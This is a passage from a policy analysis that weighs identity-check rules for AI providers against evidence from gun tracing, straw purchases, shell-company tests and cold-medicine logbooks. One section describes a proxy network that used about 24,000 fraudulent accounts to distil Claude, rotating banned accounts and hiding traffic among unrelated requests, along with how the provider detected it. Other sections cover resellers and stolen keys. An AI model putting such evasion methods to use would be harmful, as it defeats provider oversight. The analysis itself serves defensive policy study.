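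According to the fact sheet, traces also play a critical part in solving "thousands of crimes per year", but it doesn't give the number of arrests or cleared cases or explain how ATF arrived at "thousands". Even if the number were 9,000, that would be less than 2 percent of the 477,401 traces that reached a buyer in the 2025 fiscal year. ATF publishes the number of defendants convicted in its own cases, 5,451 that year, but not how many of those cases depended on a trace. It would have trouble finding this out for cases in the rest of the country, because other police forces don't have to tell it why they want a gun traced or what came of the trace.

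A low percentage would not by itself show that tracing fails, because in many traces there is no unknown offender to find. Asher found that police recover nearly 10 percent of traced guns in connection with a violent crime and 7 percent after a drug offence. The most common categories are vaguer: a gun "under investigation", illegal possession, another weapons offence, or a gun that somebody found. If officers stop a man with a gun he is not legally allowed to have, they already have the offender. It would be more useful to know how many cases had a gun and a crime but no suspect, and what share of those a trace helped to solve, but ATF's published figures don't isolate those cases.

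ATF's fact sheet describes five investigations, in two of which a trace led directly to the offender. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, the trace of a rifle he had left behind gave police the name of a man they had not suspected, and they arrested him within hours. After the Los Angeles mass shooting of January 2023, a search of California's own system found nothing on the gun, but ATF's trace identified the buyer, and police found his registered car the next day.

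Agents used traces differently in the other three cases. In Nashville in 2023, agents used traces to find the shops where a school shooter had bought guns, and the shops' video and staff helped establish that the shooter had acted alone. In Butler, Pennsylvania, where a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in 2024, the trace led to the rifle's buyer, but agents needed further intelligence to identify the shooter. The fifth was a smuggling investigation.

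The Highland Park and Los Angeles cases are convincing because, without the traces, more people might have died before the police worked out whom to look for. But both men had bought the gun themselves, under their own names, and had not tried to hide it. In most cases, the link between a gun's buyer and its user is less direct.

### The buyer and the person found with the gun

ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, part of its National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment, compares the buyer of a gun with its possessor, the person police linked to it. ATF reports the results as shares of the guns it could trace to a buyer. The table also includes failed traces, to show what police could expect from 100 requests.

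| Result of the trace, guns recovered in the US in 2022 and 2023 | Per 100 guns |
|---|---|
| ATF found no buyer | 20.4 |
| ATF found a buyer, but someone else had the gun | 44.4 |
| ATF found a buyer, and police had no known possessor | 25.0 |
| ATF found a buyer, who also had the gun | 10.2 |

When police knew both the buyer and the person with the gun, they were the same person in 19 percent of cases. The figure for 2017 to 2021 was 17 percent, so the low share isn't specific to the pandemic years. The buyers had shown identity documents to a licensed dealer, who also had to run a background check. The identity on the form was presumably real in nearly every case, but it usually belonged to someone other than the person with the gun.

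In the 10 cases where buyer and possessor match, the police already had the possessor's name. A trace can still help the prosecution by showing that the defendant bought the gun, but it doesn't tell the police whom to look for. In the 44 cases where the two differ, the buyer may be a straw purchaser, the victim of a theft, or someone who legally sold the gun years ago, and a detective has to ask the buyer which. Federal agents traced handguns from the mass shooting at Kansas City's 2024 Super Bowl rally to straw purchasers, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 5* (2026). Just over 1 percent of the guns traced between 2019 and 2023 had once been officers' service weapons or had been in police custody as evidence.

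The remaining 25 cases, with a buyer and no possessor, are the ones in which a trace can solve a crime. Nobody knows how often the buyer was the offender. If the proportion were the same 19 percent, traces would have pointed to the offender for about 24,000 guns a year. That is probably too high, since someone who expects a trace has good reason not to leave behind a gun bought in his own name, and many of these guns will have been found by passers-by, with no crime to solve. The estimate does suggest that "thousands of crimes per year" is possible, but it depends on the assumed 19 percent.

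ATF's account of how offenders get guns is consistent with the mismatch. In its *Final Recommendations*, which draws on research by Philip Cook and colleagues, ATF writes that people legally barred from having a gun seldom buy from a dealer or in any sale that involves a check, and instead turn to acquaintances and street sellers. The people most likely to commit a gun crime are therefore the least likely to appear in the records. Any record of checked buyers will have this bias if the goods can be passed on after the sale.

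How much KYC rules would help trace AI misuse depends on whether verified accounts change hands as easily as guns do. In the previous section's worked example, a KYC record had a 50 percent chance of naming the offender. If that chance were only 19 percent, as with guns, investigators would find 11 offenders instead of 30, about the same as with no rule.

Tracing may work better for AI accounts than for guns. A gun works for decades and its maker can't switch it off, whereas a provider can close an account when its use starts to look like a different person's. Lending an account is also risky for its original owner, because the provider may ban them. But a gun's buyer has to hand it over in person, while someone selling a login can email it to a stranger on another continent. I would put the figure for AI accounts somewhere between 19 and 50 percent, but the gun data aren't enough to determine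 where in that range it falls.

### How quickly guns reach offenders

ATF measures the time between a gun's last known retail sale and the day the police recover it. The median was 4.2 years in 2017, fell to 2.1 in 2021 and rose to 2.9 in 2023. In 2023 the police recovered 20 percent of traced guns within a year of sale and 49 percent within three years. Asher links the 2021 low to the buying surge of 2020 and 2021, when many new guns were soon used in crimes.

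ATF uses these times to argue that offenders get many of their guns through diversion, in which a buyer passes on a newly bought gun, and not mainly through theft. It reasons that burglars take whatever guns are in the house, so stolen guns should have roughly the same spread of ages as all the guns that dealers have sold. Traced guns tend to be newer. Guns sold in 2022 were 6.7 percent of all those sold between 2003 and 2022, but 22 percent of the traced guns that police recovered in 2023.

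The absence of old guns from the data, because they are harder to trace, can't explain much of the result. Even if every gun that ATF failed to trace in 2023 had been old, guns sold in 2022 would still have made up about 17.5 percent of recoveries, or 2.6 times their share.

The comparison can't show how the new guns moved after they were sold. Straw purchases would produce this pattern, but so would quick, legal private sales or buyers misusing their own guns within months. Thieves may also come across newer guns more often if recent buyers are more likely to carry them or leave them in cars. The method assumes that a gun's age doesn't affect its chance of being stolen, and ATF does not test that assumption.

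The sample has problems too. In a standard disclaimer, printed in its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)*, ATF warns that police do not trace every crime gun, that some traced guns were never used in a crime, and that traced guns are not a random sample. ATF argues that the data are representative where police trace every gun they recover. But only twelve states and the District of Columbia require this, and by August 2024 about 55 percent of US police agencies had signed up for ATF's online tracing system. National percentages, including the 19 percent above, therefore describe the guns that police chose to trace.

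### How long the records stay useful

In May 2026 ATF proposed letting dealers destroy their sale records after 20 or 30 years. Dealers must currently keep them for as long as they stay in business. ATF would also destroy the closed dealers' records in its own archive 20 or 30 years after receiving them. It wants to cut storage costs and calm fears that the archive amounts to a registry of gun owners.

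ATF's proposal contains the best available figures on the value of old records. In the 2024 fiscal year, 89 percent of successful traces used records less than 20 years old. The other 49,920 used older records, including 29,377 that used records more than 30 years old. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (2026), published on a site that Everytown runs, Chelsea Parsons objects that a small percentage of a large total is still a large number. ATF replies that an older gun has probably had more owners, so the name at the end of the trace is less useful.

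The proposal probably overestimates the damage from a 20-year limit by treating all 49,920 traces as lost. ATF reports that 48,319 traces in 2024 relied on records more than 20 years old from closed dealers, which suggests that nearly all the old records in use came from ATF's archive. Under the proposal, the 20 years for archived records would start when ATF received the record, not when the dealer sold the gun. If a dealer who closed in 2015 handed over a form from 1996, ATF could keep it until 2035. Even when the law allowed dealers to destroy old records, this accounted for only 1,349 failed traces out of 528,058 in the 2021 fiscal year.

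ATF, which runs the tracing system, had good reason to estimate the value of a trace in this proposal because it was weighing lost traces against savings. Yet after more than half a century of record keeping, it could count traces but could not quantify their effect on crime. It wrote only that failed traces could delay or hinder efforts to stop violent offenders, and that firm conclusions about public safety were difficult to draw.

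AI customer records would not need to last nearly as long as gun sale records, because a person must have a working account when they send a request to a model. The two-year retention period in the Commerce Department's draft would cover most investigations, provided that the provider had kept its request log long enough for investigators to find the right customer file.

### Ballistic matching does not need a buyer

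Police often credit "crime gun intelligence" with solving shootings, but the phrase covers both traces and ballistic matching. In ballistic matching, a machine photographs the marks a gun leaves on a cartridge case and compares them with millions of images from other shootings. ATF runs the national database for this, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network. A match can show that the same gun was fired at two scenes, so the detectives on each case can pool their witnesses and video without knowing who bought the gun.

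ATF counts a likely match from the images as a lead, and a match that an examiner has confirmed as a hit. By December 2023 the network had produced about 1,060,000 leads and 150,000 hits, or 14 hits for every 100 leads. In the 2025 fiscal year it produced 193,269 leads and 3,849 hits, or 2 per 100. Detectives can follow up a lead without waiting for a laboratory to confirm it, and laboratories may now confirm only what a court will need, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the machines have got worse. Here too, the number of leads is a poor guide to the number of arrests.

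ATF also cites different kinds of evidence for ballistic imaging and gun tracing. For imaging, it cites academic studies, including several by Anthony Braga and Glenn Pierce on the Boston police, and says that the technology improves the arrest and prosecution of violent offenders. For its recommendation that every police force trace every crime gun, it relies mostly on its own counts, such as the 17 percent of its trafficking investigations between 2017 and 2021 that began with a review of trace data.

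Using gun policing as evidence for KYC requires separating the effect of purchase records from that of other police work. According to the Center for American Progress, ATF has more than 60 crime gun intelligence centres, which bring together detectives, prosecutors, forensic scientists and analysts. If a city opens a centre and its clearance rate for shootings (the share that police count as solved) rises, the cause could be ballistic matches, traces, extra staff or better communication between prosecutors and detectives. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these. To isolate the effect of purchase records, a police force would have to do something like deliver trace results immediately in a random half of its cases and a few weeks later in the other half, then compare arrests. Such a trial would be cheap, but police chiefs might reasonably refuse to delay a trace after a murder.

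The closest AI equivalent of ballistic matching is linking suspicious accounts, which providers can also do without legal names. So the success of ballistic matching, however large, is a reason to keep and compare logs, but gives little support to passport checks.

### Finding the sellers behind many traces

A trace that fails to identify an offender can still be useful when investigators combine it with thousands of others. One gun that goes from a shop to a crime scene in four months could be bad luck, but fifty from the same shop suggest that buyers have learned to go there or that the staff don't ask many questions. ATF treats a gun that turns up within three years of sale as a possible sign of trafficking. It also requires dealers to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, and nearly 10 percent of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer in 2023 came from such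 multiple sales.

In a 2023 investigation around Atlanta, a dealer reported suspicious bulk purchases by young men paying cash. ATF used traces to find other shops selling the same kind of weapon to the same network, and by the end it had traced about 116 guns. Prosecutors charged nine people, including a man who was directing the purchases from inside a Georgia prison. The investigation needed real names in the dealers' files because agents had to find the buyers and work up from them to whoever was directing the purchases. This could work even if the buyers weren't the people who would fire the guns.

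Trace counts alone do not show which sellers are careless. In 2023, ATF traced about 95,000 guns to sales by pawnbrokers and 273,000 to sales by ordinary dealers. With only about 5,900 licensed pawnbrokers, that is roughly 16 traced guns per pawnbroker, against 5 per ordinary dealer. Guns from pawnbrokers were also recovered sooner after sale, with a median of 2.1 years against 2.9 for ordinary dealers in 2022 and 2023. Pawnbrokers may be careless, but it is equally possible that the average pawnbroker sells more guns than the average dealer, since many dealers sell very few, or that pawnshops are in neighbourhoods where the police recover more guns. A fair comparison would require knowing how many guns each shop sells and to whom, and ATF has only an estimate of minimum sales for the whole country.

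Outsiders can't easily check, either. In June 2026 the gun control group Brady sued ATF and the Justice Department for refusing to release information on which dealers sell the most crime guns (Diaz (2026), in *Gun control group sues ATF over records release*). ATF publishes even its yearly national figures irregularly, and Asher notes that its 2024 data did not come out until the summer of 2026.

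Finding a bad shop also helps only if someone then changes what it does. ATF inspectors recommended revoking the licence in 83 of 8,472 compliance inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, though another 881 ended with the business closing or giving up its licence. If a shop becomes stricter, its own traces will fall whether or not fewer guns reach offenders, because buyers may go to another shop. A better test is whether the number of newly sold guns recovered from offenders across the area falls, compared with similar cities where no shop changed its practices. Even that would show an effect on the supply of new guns, not on shootings, since offenders can use old guns.

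AI providers could do the same with the apps and resellers that buy from them, and more easily. A provider knows how many requests each business customer sends, so it can calculate the rate of abuse per million requests, while ATF can't calculate a comparable rate for gun shops. The provider can see that one reseller's traffic contains twenty times as much phishing as another's without knowing end users' names. But it does need to know who runs the reseller, so that it can warn the owner and prevent them from returning under a new company name.

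## Tests of whether identity checks stop borrowed names

The customer in a straw purchase usually has a clean record and a valid driving licence. The gun dealer looks at the licence, runs the background check and has the customer sign a federal form declaring that they are the actual buyer. That declaration is the only false statement on the form. If the police recover the gun a year later, a successful trace leads them to the customer who signed the form instead of the actual buyer.

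The police can still ask the buyer who has the gun now. How much they learn depends on how well the buyer knows that person. A woman who bought a pistol for her boyfriend knows his name, his address and probably his friends, though she may not want to tell. Someone a stranger paid $200 in a car park to buy one may have only a first name and a dead phone number.

People who repeatedly buy for others are easier to notice. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* covers 9,708 closed investigations that agents opened between 2017 and 2021. Those involving straw buyers averaged about 11 guns each, which leaves a cluster of forms for an investigator to find. Across all the investigations, 39 percent of the traceable guns that police recovered turned up within a year of sale, compared with 20 percent of all guns traced in 2023.

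Identifying the end user is harder than identifying the middleman. Agents identified at least one trafficker in 80 percent of the investigations, but at least one end user in only about 45 percent. Those figures include thefts and unlicensed dealing as well as straw purchases. They also come from cases that agents thought worth opening, so a detective following up an ordinary trace would probably do worse.

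### Asking gun dealers to sell to a stand-in

Sorenson and Vittes tested by telephone whether handgun dealers would turn away a straw buyer (*Buying a handgun for someone else*, 2003). Interviewers called 120 dealers, six in each of the 20 largest US cities with at least ten dealers. They told each dealer one of three stories, chosen at random. The caller wanted a handgun for themselves, as a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, or for a girlfriend or boyfriend who "needs it". Buying a gift is legal, but the last purchase would not be.

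| What the caller said | Dealers willing to sell |
|---|---|
| The gun is for me | 87.5% |
| It is a gift for my partner | 70.8% |
| My partner needs me to buy it | 52.5% |

One dealer in eight would not agree to the ordinary sale, so the illegal request put off about two in five of the dealers who would otherwise have sold. When the interviewers told 20 dealers outright that the partner was not allowed to buy a gun, four still agreed to the sale.

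Researchers at the University of California, Davis, made similar calls to California dealers in 2005. A woman said her boyfriend had asked her to buy him a gun. Of the 149 dealers who gave an answer, 30 (20 percent) agreed to the sale, and 14 of those warned her that she would be responsible for whatever he did with the gun. Nine others refused but told her how to buy the gun anyway, or said they would ignore what she had told them if she came to the shop. California regulates gun dealers more strictly than most states, which may explain much of the difference from 2003.

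The California calls also showed how easily such tests can be skewed. One of the two callers, who was younger and had a higher voice, got far fewer positive answers from the same script. Many dealers took the purchase for a gift, although the script was meant to rule that out. Dealers who had sold more guns that police later traced were no more likely to say yes than the rest, so a high trace count doesn't reliably identify dealers who will go along with a straw purchase.

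Real straw buyers have no reason to explain themselves, and one who keeps quiet looks to the dealer like any other customer. The 87.5 percent figure is therefore probably the most relevant to them. The lower figures show how often sellers act on a warning they would seldom get in practice. An AI provider that opens accounts automatically doesn't even have a clerk who might notice a customer taking instructions over the phone.

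### Asking for a company with no name on it

A larger experiment tested whether businesses ask for identity documents at all. Shell companies exist mainly on paper but can hold bank accounts and property. International rules set by the Financial Action Task Force require countries to make sure the authorities can find out who really controls these companies. In practice, this duty often falls on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients.

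For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as non-compliant if it offered a company without asking for any document.

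Among the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. The most common response was no reply, but this doesn't seem to have been a polite refusal. When the researchers later sent those firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, sending over 5,400 emails to a new list of firms. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

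| Response, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer looking for an untraceable company had to email 11 firms on average in the first round and 10 in the second. The difference is too small to mean much, and the two lists of firms were not the same. Although governments had spent the decade tightening the rules on company ownership, there is no sign that buying an anonymous company became harder. Some of the new rules required no proof. For example, Britain made companies declare their owners in a public register, where one owner was listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, because nobody checked the entries.

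The researchers assigned different emails at random, so they could also see what changed a firm's behaviour. Citing international law had no significant effect, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). An offer to pay extra for confidentiality lowered the share of firms asking for certified ID from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. The share offering a company without asking for ID also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, and more firms did not reply, so the offer may have scared off about as many firms as it tempted.

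Mentioning the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, reduced the share of American firms that offered an anonymous company, from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. The share that asked for documents stayed at about 2 percent, while the share that never replied rose from 73 to 80 percent. Such a threat may keep a suspicious customer out, but it doesn't produce a record that could identify him.

Where the firm was based mattered more than what the email said. A customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find an anonymous company, 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in rich countries were significantly less compliant, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Findley and his co-authors attribute high compliance to licensing and regulation, since several countries that regulate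 these firms had near-perfect records. Some of the perfect scores may be luck. A country that received only 25 emails and had firms no better than average would still have about an 11 percent chance of showing no violations. The gap between tax havens as a group and rich countries is too large to be luck.

A firm that asks for a passport may still get the passport of a stand-in. In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a cargo plane leased by a New Zealand shell company and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company's papers named a real woman, Lu Zhang, and a New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address. As Findley and colleagues recount, the court soon discharged her because she clearly knew nothing of any other crime. The researchers could not measure how often this happens from their emails, because they stopped once a firm had told them which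 documents it wanted. To go further, they would have had to commit a crime by signing legal papers in false names.

### What happens to people who lie on the form

People whose names are on record have a reason to refuse to act as stand-ins if the law is likely to punish them for it. Straw buyers, who stand in for the real buyer of a gun, appeared in 39.5 percent of the trafficking investigations in which ATF agents could tell how the guns had moved, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*. The share rose from 38.1 percent in 2017 to 42.6 percent in 2021. Corrupt dealers appeared in fewer than 2 percent, so most straw buyers seem to get their guns from dealers who aren't in on the scheme, or at least couldn't be shown to be.

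*Law Enforcement* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined prosecutions of people who failed the background check for buying a gun. These people had declared on the form that they were allowed to have one. About 8.6 million federal checks in fiscal year 2017 led to 112,090 refusals. The federal firearms agency, ATF, referred 12,710 of those to its field offices for investigation, and by June 2018 federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases. *Thousands Lie To Try And Buy A Gun* (New, 2019) found that prosecutors in the Northern District of Texas brought one case over a false statement to acquire a gun in 2017 and four in 2018.

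These buyers lied about themselves and were caught by the check, whereas a straw buyer passes it. The 12 prosecutions therefore don't measure how the courts treat straw purchases, though campaigners sometimes quote them as if they did. They do show that a false signature alone matters little to prosecutors. In each of these cases the authorities had a name, a signed form and a record suggesting that the buyer had lied. Federal officials told GAO that the cases took a lot of work and might do little for public safety compared with gun violence cases. State prosecutors said it was hard to prove that a buyer knew the law barred them.

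But the small number of prosecutions is partly a matter of priorities. Ten of the 13 states that GAO asked did not investigate refused gun buyers. One of the other three reported about 1,900 referrals and 470 convictions in 2017, and those convictions were nearly 40 times the number of federal prosecutions. ATF later considered sending a warning letter to every refused buyer it did not investigate, but decided that the cost outweighed the benefit.

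Prosecutors pursue trafficking more seriously. ATF referred 5,826 people for prosecution from its 2017–2021 trafficking investigations. Grand juries or prosecutors charged about three-quarters of them, and courts convicted 92 percent of those charged. ATF recommended a charge of lying to a dealer against 1,073 people, or about one for every three investigations that involved straw buyers. The ratio is rough because some of the 1,073 may have lied about their own records and some straw buyers will have faced other charges.

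In June 2022, Congress made straw purchasing a federal crime in its own right, so prosecutors no longer have to treat it mainly as a lie on a form. In the law's early months, federal prosecutors charged 207 people under it, 80 of them under the straw-purchase provision, according to NCJA, an association of US criminal justice agencies. The Justice Department later put the total at more than 500 defendants. This is a real increase, but it is still small compared with the hundreds of thousands of guns that ATF traces each year to someone other than the person who had them.

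A prosecution can also reach the person behind the purchase. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Charged in Scheme to “Straw Purchase” Firearms* describes an Alabama case in which a grand jury indicted both a buyer and an alleged partner over gun purchases in late 2024. Only the buyer faced the additional charge of making a false statement. Prosecutors can offer a buyer facing a charge like that leniency in return for the other person's name. Someone who rents out an AI account usually risks no more than losing it, so the police have much less to bargain with.

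### The 24,000 accounts

The clearest public evidence of false names on AI accounts came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were doing this for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distil Claude and does not sell access in China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

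The companies got their access through commercial proxy services that resell Claude and other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network spread requests across these accounts, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

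Anthropic did not publish what checks the 24,000 accounts had passed. It said it had since strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. That suggests many of the accounts had claimed a special status that Anthropic did not check closely enough. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for passports and other photo ID only in April, so probably few if any of the 24,000 had shown one. The case therefore shows how easily a reseller can collect accounts when sign-up checks are weak, but it doesn't show that a passport check would have failed.

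Anthropic also identified the users without having reliable names for them. It matched IP addresses, shared payment methods, and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, the timing fit the company's published product plans.

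This is the best evidence so far that logs can do much of what advocates expect of KYC. But the users were unusually easy to recognise because they worked for well-known companies, had public profiles and sent a very large number of similar requests. Someone who uses a proxy service to write 30 blackmail letters has no product plans to compare with their traffic. Their requests would have been among the "unrelated customer requests" that the network used as cover, and only the people running the network could have identified them.

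### Unofficial resellers and stolen keys

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this resale market by looking at who uses it openly. The researchers found 92 projects from two large AI conferences in 2024 whose published code called a commercial model. In 21 of them (23 percent), the code sent requests to an unofficial reseller. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and others don't offer direct access. Lower prices were also a draw.

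The provider's records lead at best to the reseller, or to the person whose identity it used to open the account, and an investigator then has to find the reseller. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, and tracing a customer of one of those would depend on someone having kept the records.

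The provider may also have no record. The researchers tested 24 connections sold by three of the services, using a method that identifies a model from its answers. Eleven failed the test, and some of those matched a different model from the one advertised. Such tests can be wrong, and three services can't represent the whole market. But if a reseller sells "GPT-5" and secretly runs a cheaper model, OpenAI will have no log to give the police.

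All of this describes researchers who published their code, so it is weak evidence of how many criminals use the same services. But it does show that many customers are ordinary people with ordinary reasons. Neither the police nor a provider that finds a reseller's account can assume that the people behind it are offenders.

Stolen keys, like those in the LameHug malware, are a different problem because the registered account holder never agreed to their use. The victim is likely to cooperate, but a straw buyer may not. The table compares what investigators might get from each kind of borrowed account.

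| How the offender got access | Name on the provider's record | What that person might be able to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Paid someone to lend or open an account | The lender | A payment or a contact, if they will admit their own part |
| Bought access from an unofficial reseller | The reseller, or a stranger whose identity it used | The customer's account and request, if the reseller kept logs |
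| Stole a key or a login | The victim | When the theft happened and which computer leaked the key |

### Would stricter checks close the gap?

Advocates of KYC can reasonably answer that most of these failures happened where the checks were weak. The people behind the fraudulent Anthropic accounts had probably shown no passports, and the worst company-formation firms asked for no identification. Providers could require a government document and a live face check, limit each person to one account, and make resellers identify their own customers.

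The shell-company results support part of this answer. Firms in well-regulated places did ask for documents, and some of those places are far from rich, so asking is evidently affordable. But gun dealers already check identity documents in person, and in the trace data far more guns are still found with other people than with the buyer. Better checks would not stop a willing stand-in who shows a genuine passport and their own face, then passes on the login.

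Providers could repeat the face check whenever an account starts to behave differently. Someone who sold their login for a single payment would then have to stay available for later checks, perhaps at night, and many would not bother. That should raise the price of a borrowed account considerably. Repeat checks would work less well for API keys, because a program uses the key and there may be nobody at the screen to check.

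A limit of one account per person would be hardest on large operations. The network with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people willing to lend their faces. It could recruit them, much as groups of buyers formed to get around limits on cold medicine, or it could push more traffic through fewer accounts. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would be easy to miss. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 each, and accounts that busy are easier to detect.

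The limit also applies separately at each provider, so the same person could lend their name once to OpenAI, once to Anthropic and once to Google unless the companies compared records. Comparing records would strengthen the limit but also create something close to a shared register of AI users.

Duties on resellers would help with businesses that have a name and an address. In the shell-company experiment, telling middlemen about the rule made no difference, which suggests that such duties may do little if nobody inspects the resellers. A provider has more power over a reseller than an international body has over a company agent, because it can cut off the reseller's access and audit a sample of its customer files. These measures would not affect the 15 anonymous services unless the provider first noticed that their accounts belonged to resellers.

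### Sharing a gun and sharing an account

Someone who lends out an AI account can keep using it and share it with ten strangers in different countries at once, whereas a straw buyer has to hand over the gun. One lender can therefore cover for many more offenders than a straw buyer who sells one pistol. The lender need not meet any of them, and so may have no names to give the police.

On the other hand, a provider can keep monitoring an account after it is opened, which makes a false excuse harder to sustain. If a gun buyer says a burglar took the gun in 2021, often nobody can check. But an inference provider can check an account holder's claim that someone stole his login. It can see whether his usual laptop was signed in from his flat at the time of the misuse, when any new device first appeared, and which address that device connected from. Even when the account is in a stand-in's name,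 these details may help identify the person who used it.

Watching for changes will also flag innocent people. Families share logins, employees travel, and a programmer may run the same key on several servers. Challenging all these accounts would annoy many paying customers, so a provider will probably let the less obvious cases pass. With a reseller's account, the provider sees the same few machines no matter who is typing.

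Resellers reduce the value of KYC more if more offenders use them, but nobody has measured how many do. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the police found 12 offenders without the rule and 30 with it. If a third of the matched accounts belonged to unofficial resellers who kept no logs, the police would find 8 without the rule and 20 with it, so the rule would help them find 12 more offenders instead of 18.

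## What happened when other markets had to identify buyers

Governments have required pharmacies to identify people who buy cold medicine, websites to identify people who post comments, and registrars to identify people who buy web addresses. Researchers studying these rules have usually measured whether the harm fell, not whether the police identified more offenders. Their results therefore give better evidence about deterrence and displacement (offenders moving to suppliers the rule doesn't cover) than about tracing.

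### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, was the main ingredient that small illegal laboratories in the United States used to make methamphetamine. By 2004 police were reporting more than 24,000 laboratory incidents a year, a count that includes working labs, dump sites and seized equipment. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of the medicine. A federal law then limited each customer's daily and monthly purchases nationwide and required shops to keep the packs behind the counter, check photo identification and record every sale in a logbook.

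The states acted at different times, so researchers could compare those that already had a law with those that didn't. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) makes this comparison month by month from January 2002 to March 2008. It estimates that the laws cut the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36 percent. The estimated fall was 32 percent for labs that could make less than two ounces at a time and 54 percent for those that could make two to eight ounces. For the largest labs, the estimated fall of 22 percent could not be distinguished from no change.

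The number of labs may have fallen by more than the police figures showed, because some forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, which would have helped them find a greater share of the remaining labs. If the number of labs had halved while each lab's chance of discovery rose by a tenth, the police figures would have shown a fall of only 45 percent.

The study can't separate the effect of identity checks from that of the other measures, though, because states tended to introduce purchase limits, identity checks, logbooks and locked cabinets at about the same time. Locked cabinets, for example, prevent shoplifting without identifying buyers.

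Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in methamphetamine use after the laws took effect, as measured by the share of workers or hospital patients who tested positive. Nor did they find a significant change in drug arrests or in the price, which had averaged $49 a gram before the laws. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had estimated that domestic labs, excluding the largest, made about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. If the laws cut those labs' output by a third, they removed roughly 12 percent of the national supply, which importers could easily replace.

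### Many buyers making small purchases

Lab incidents began to rise again after 2007. GAO's *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013) attributes the rise mainly to a simpler way of making small batches and to "smurfing", in which drug makers recruit many people who each buy the legal amount. The recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly. A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy could resell for $30 to $100, so a person with a clean identity card could earn money in a few minutes. The data behind the 36 percent estimate end in March 2008, so it mostly describes the period before smurfing spread.

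Clerks using paper logbooks could not see what a customer had bought in another shop, so some states linked the logbooks electronically. The largest system, the National Precursor Log Exchange, checks a buyer's purchases in every participating state and prompts the clerk to refuse a sale that would exceed the limit. In 2011 it blocked about 435,000 attempted purchases in 11 states, or 2.7 percent of all attempts. Lab incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest.

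| State (start of electronic tracking) | Lab incidents in 2007 | Lab incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (2008) | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma (2006) | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee (2006) | 603 | 2,326 |

GAO concluded that tracking had not reduced lab incidents. They rose sharply even though a working database of buyers' names blocked hundreds of thousands of sales. But incidents were also rising nationally, so the table can't show whether they would have risen faster without tracking.

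In 2012 police in Tennessee identified a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity documents over nine months to buy 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The purchase-tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases, because the ring bought no more than the legal maximum under each name, which was less than ten grams. The police discovered the ring through a routine traffic stop, not through the purchase records.

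False names also made the records less useful in court. An advisory board of police and drug officials told GAO that smurfers were "corrupting" the databases so badly that prosecutors preferred to have eyewitnesses and surveillance before they filed charges or approved a search. An AI provider's customer records could lose value in the same way if defence lawyers can show that many verified accounts are in the names of people who never used them. Prosecutors would then want other evidence of who was using the accounts.

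### Blocking a sale can destroy a lead

Officers in Tennessee and Indiana described a problem relevant to the design of AI rules. Their older systems let a customer exceed the limit and then reported the violation. The excess purchase was an offence, so officers could use it to arrest the buyer or to get a warrant to search a house where they suspected a lab. The new system refused the sale, so there was no offence and no obvious suspect, and investigations took longer.

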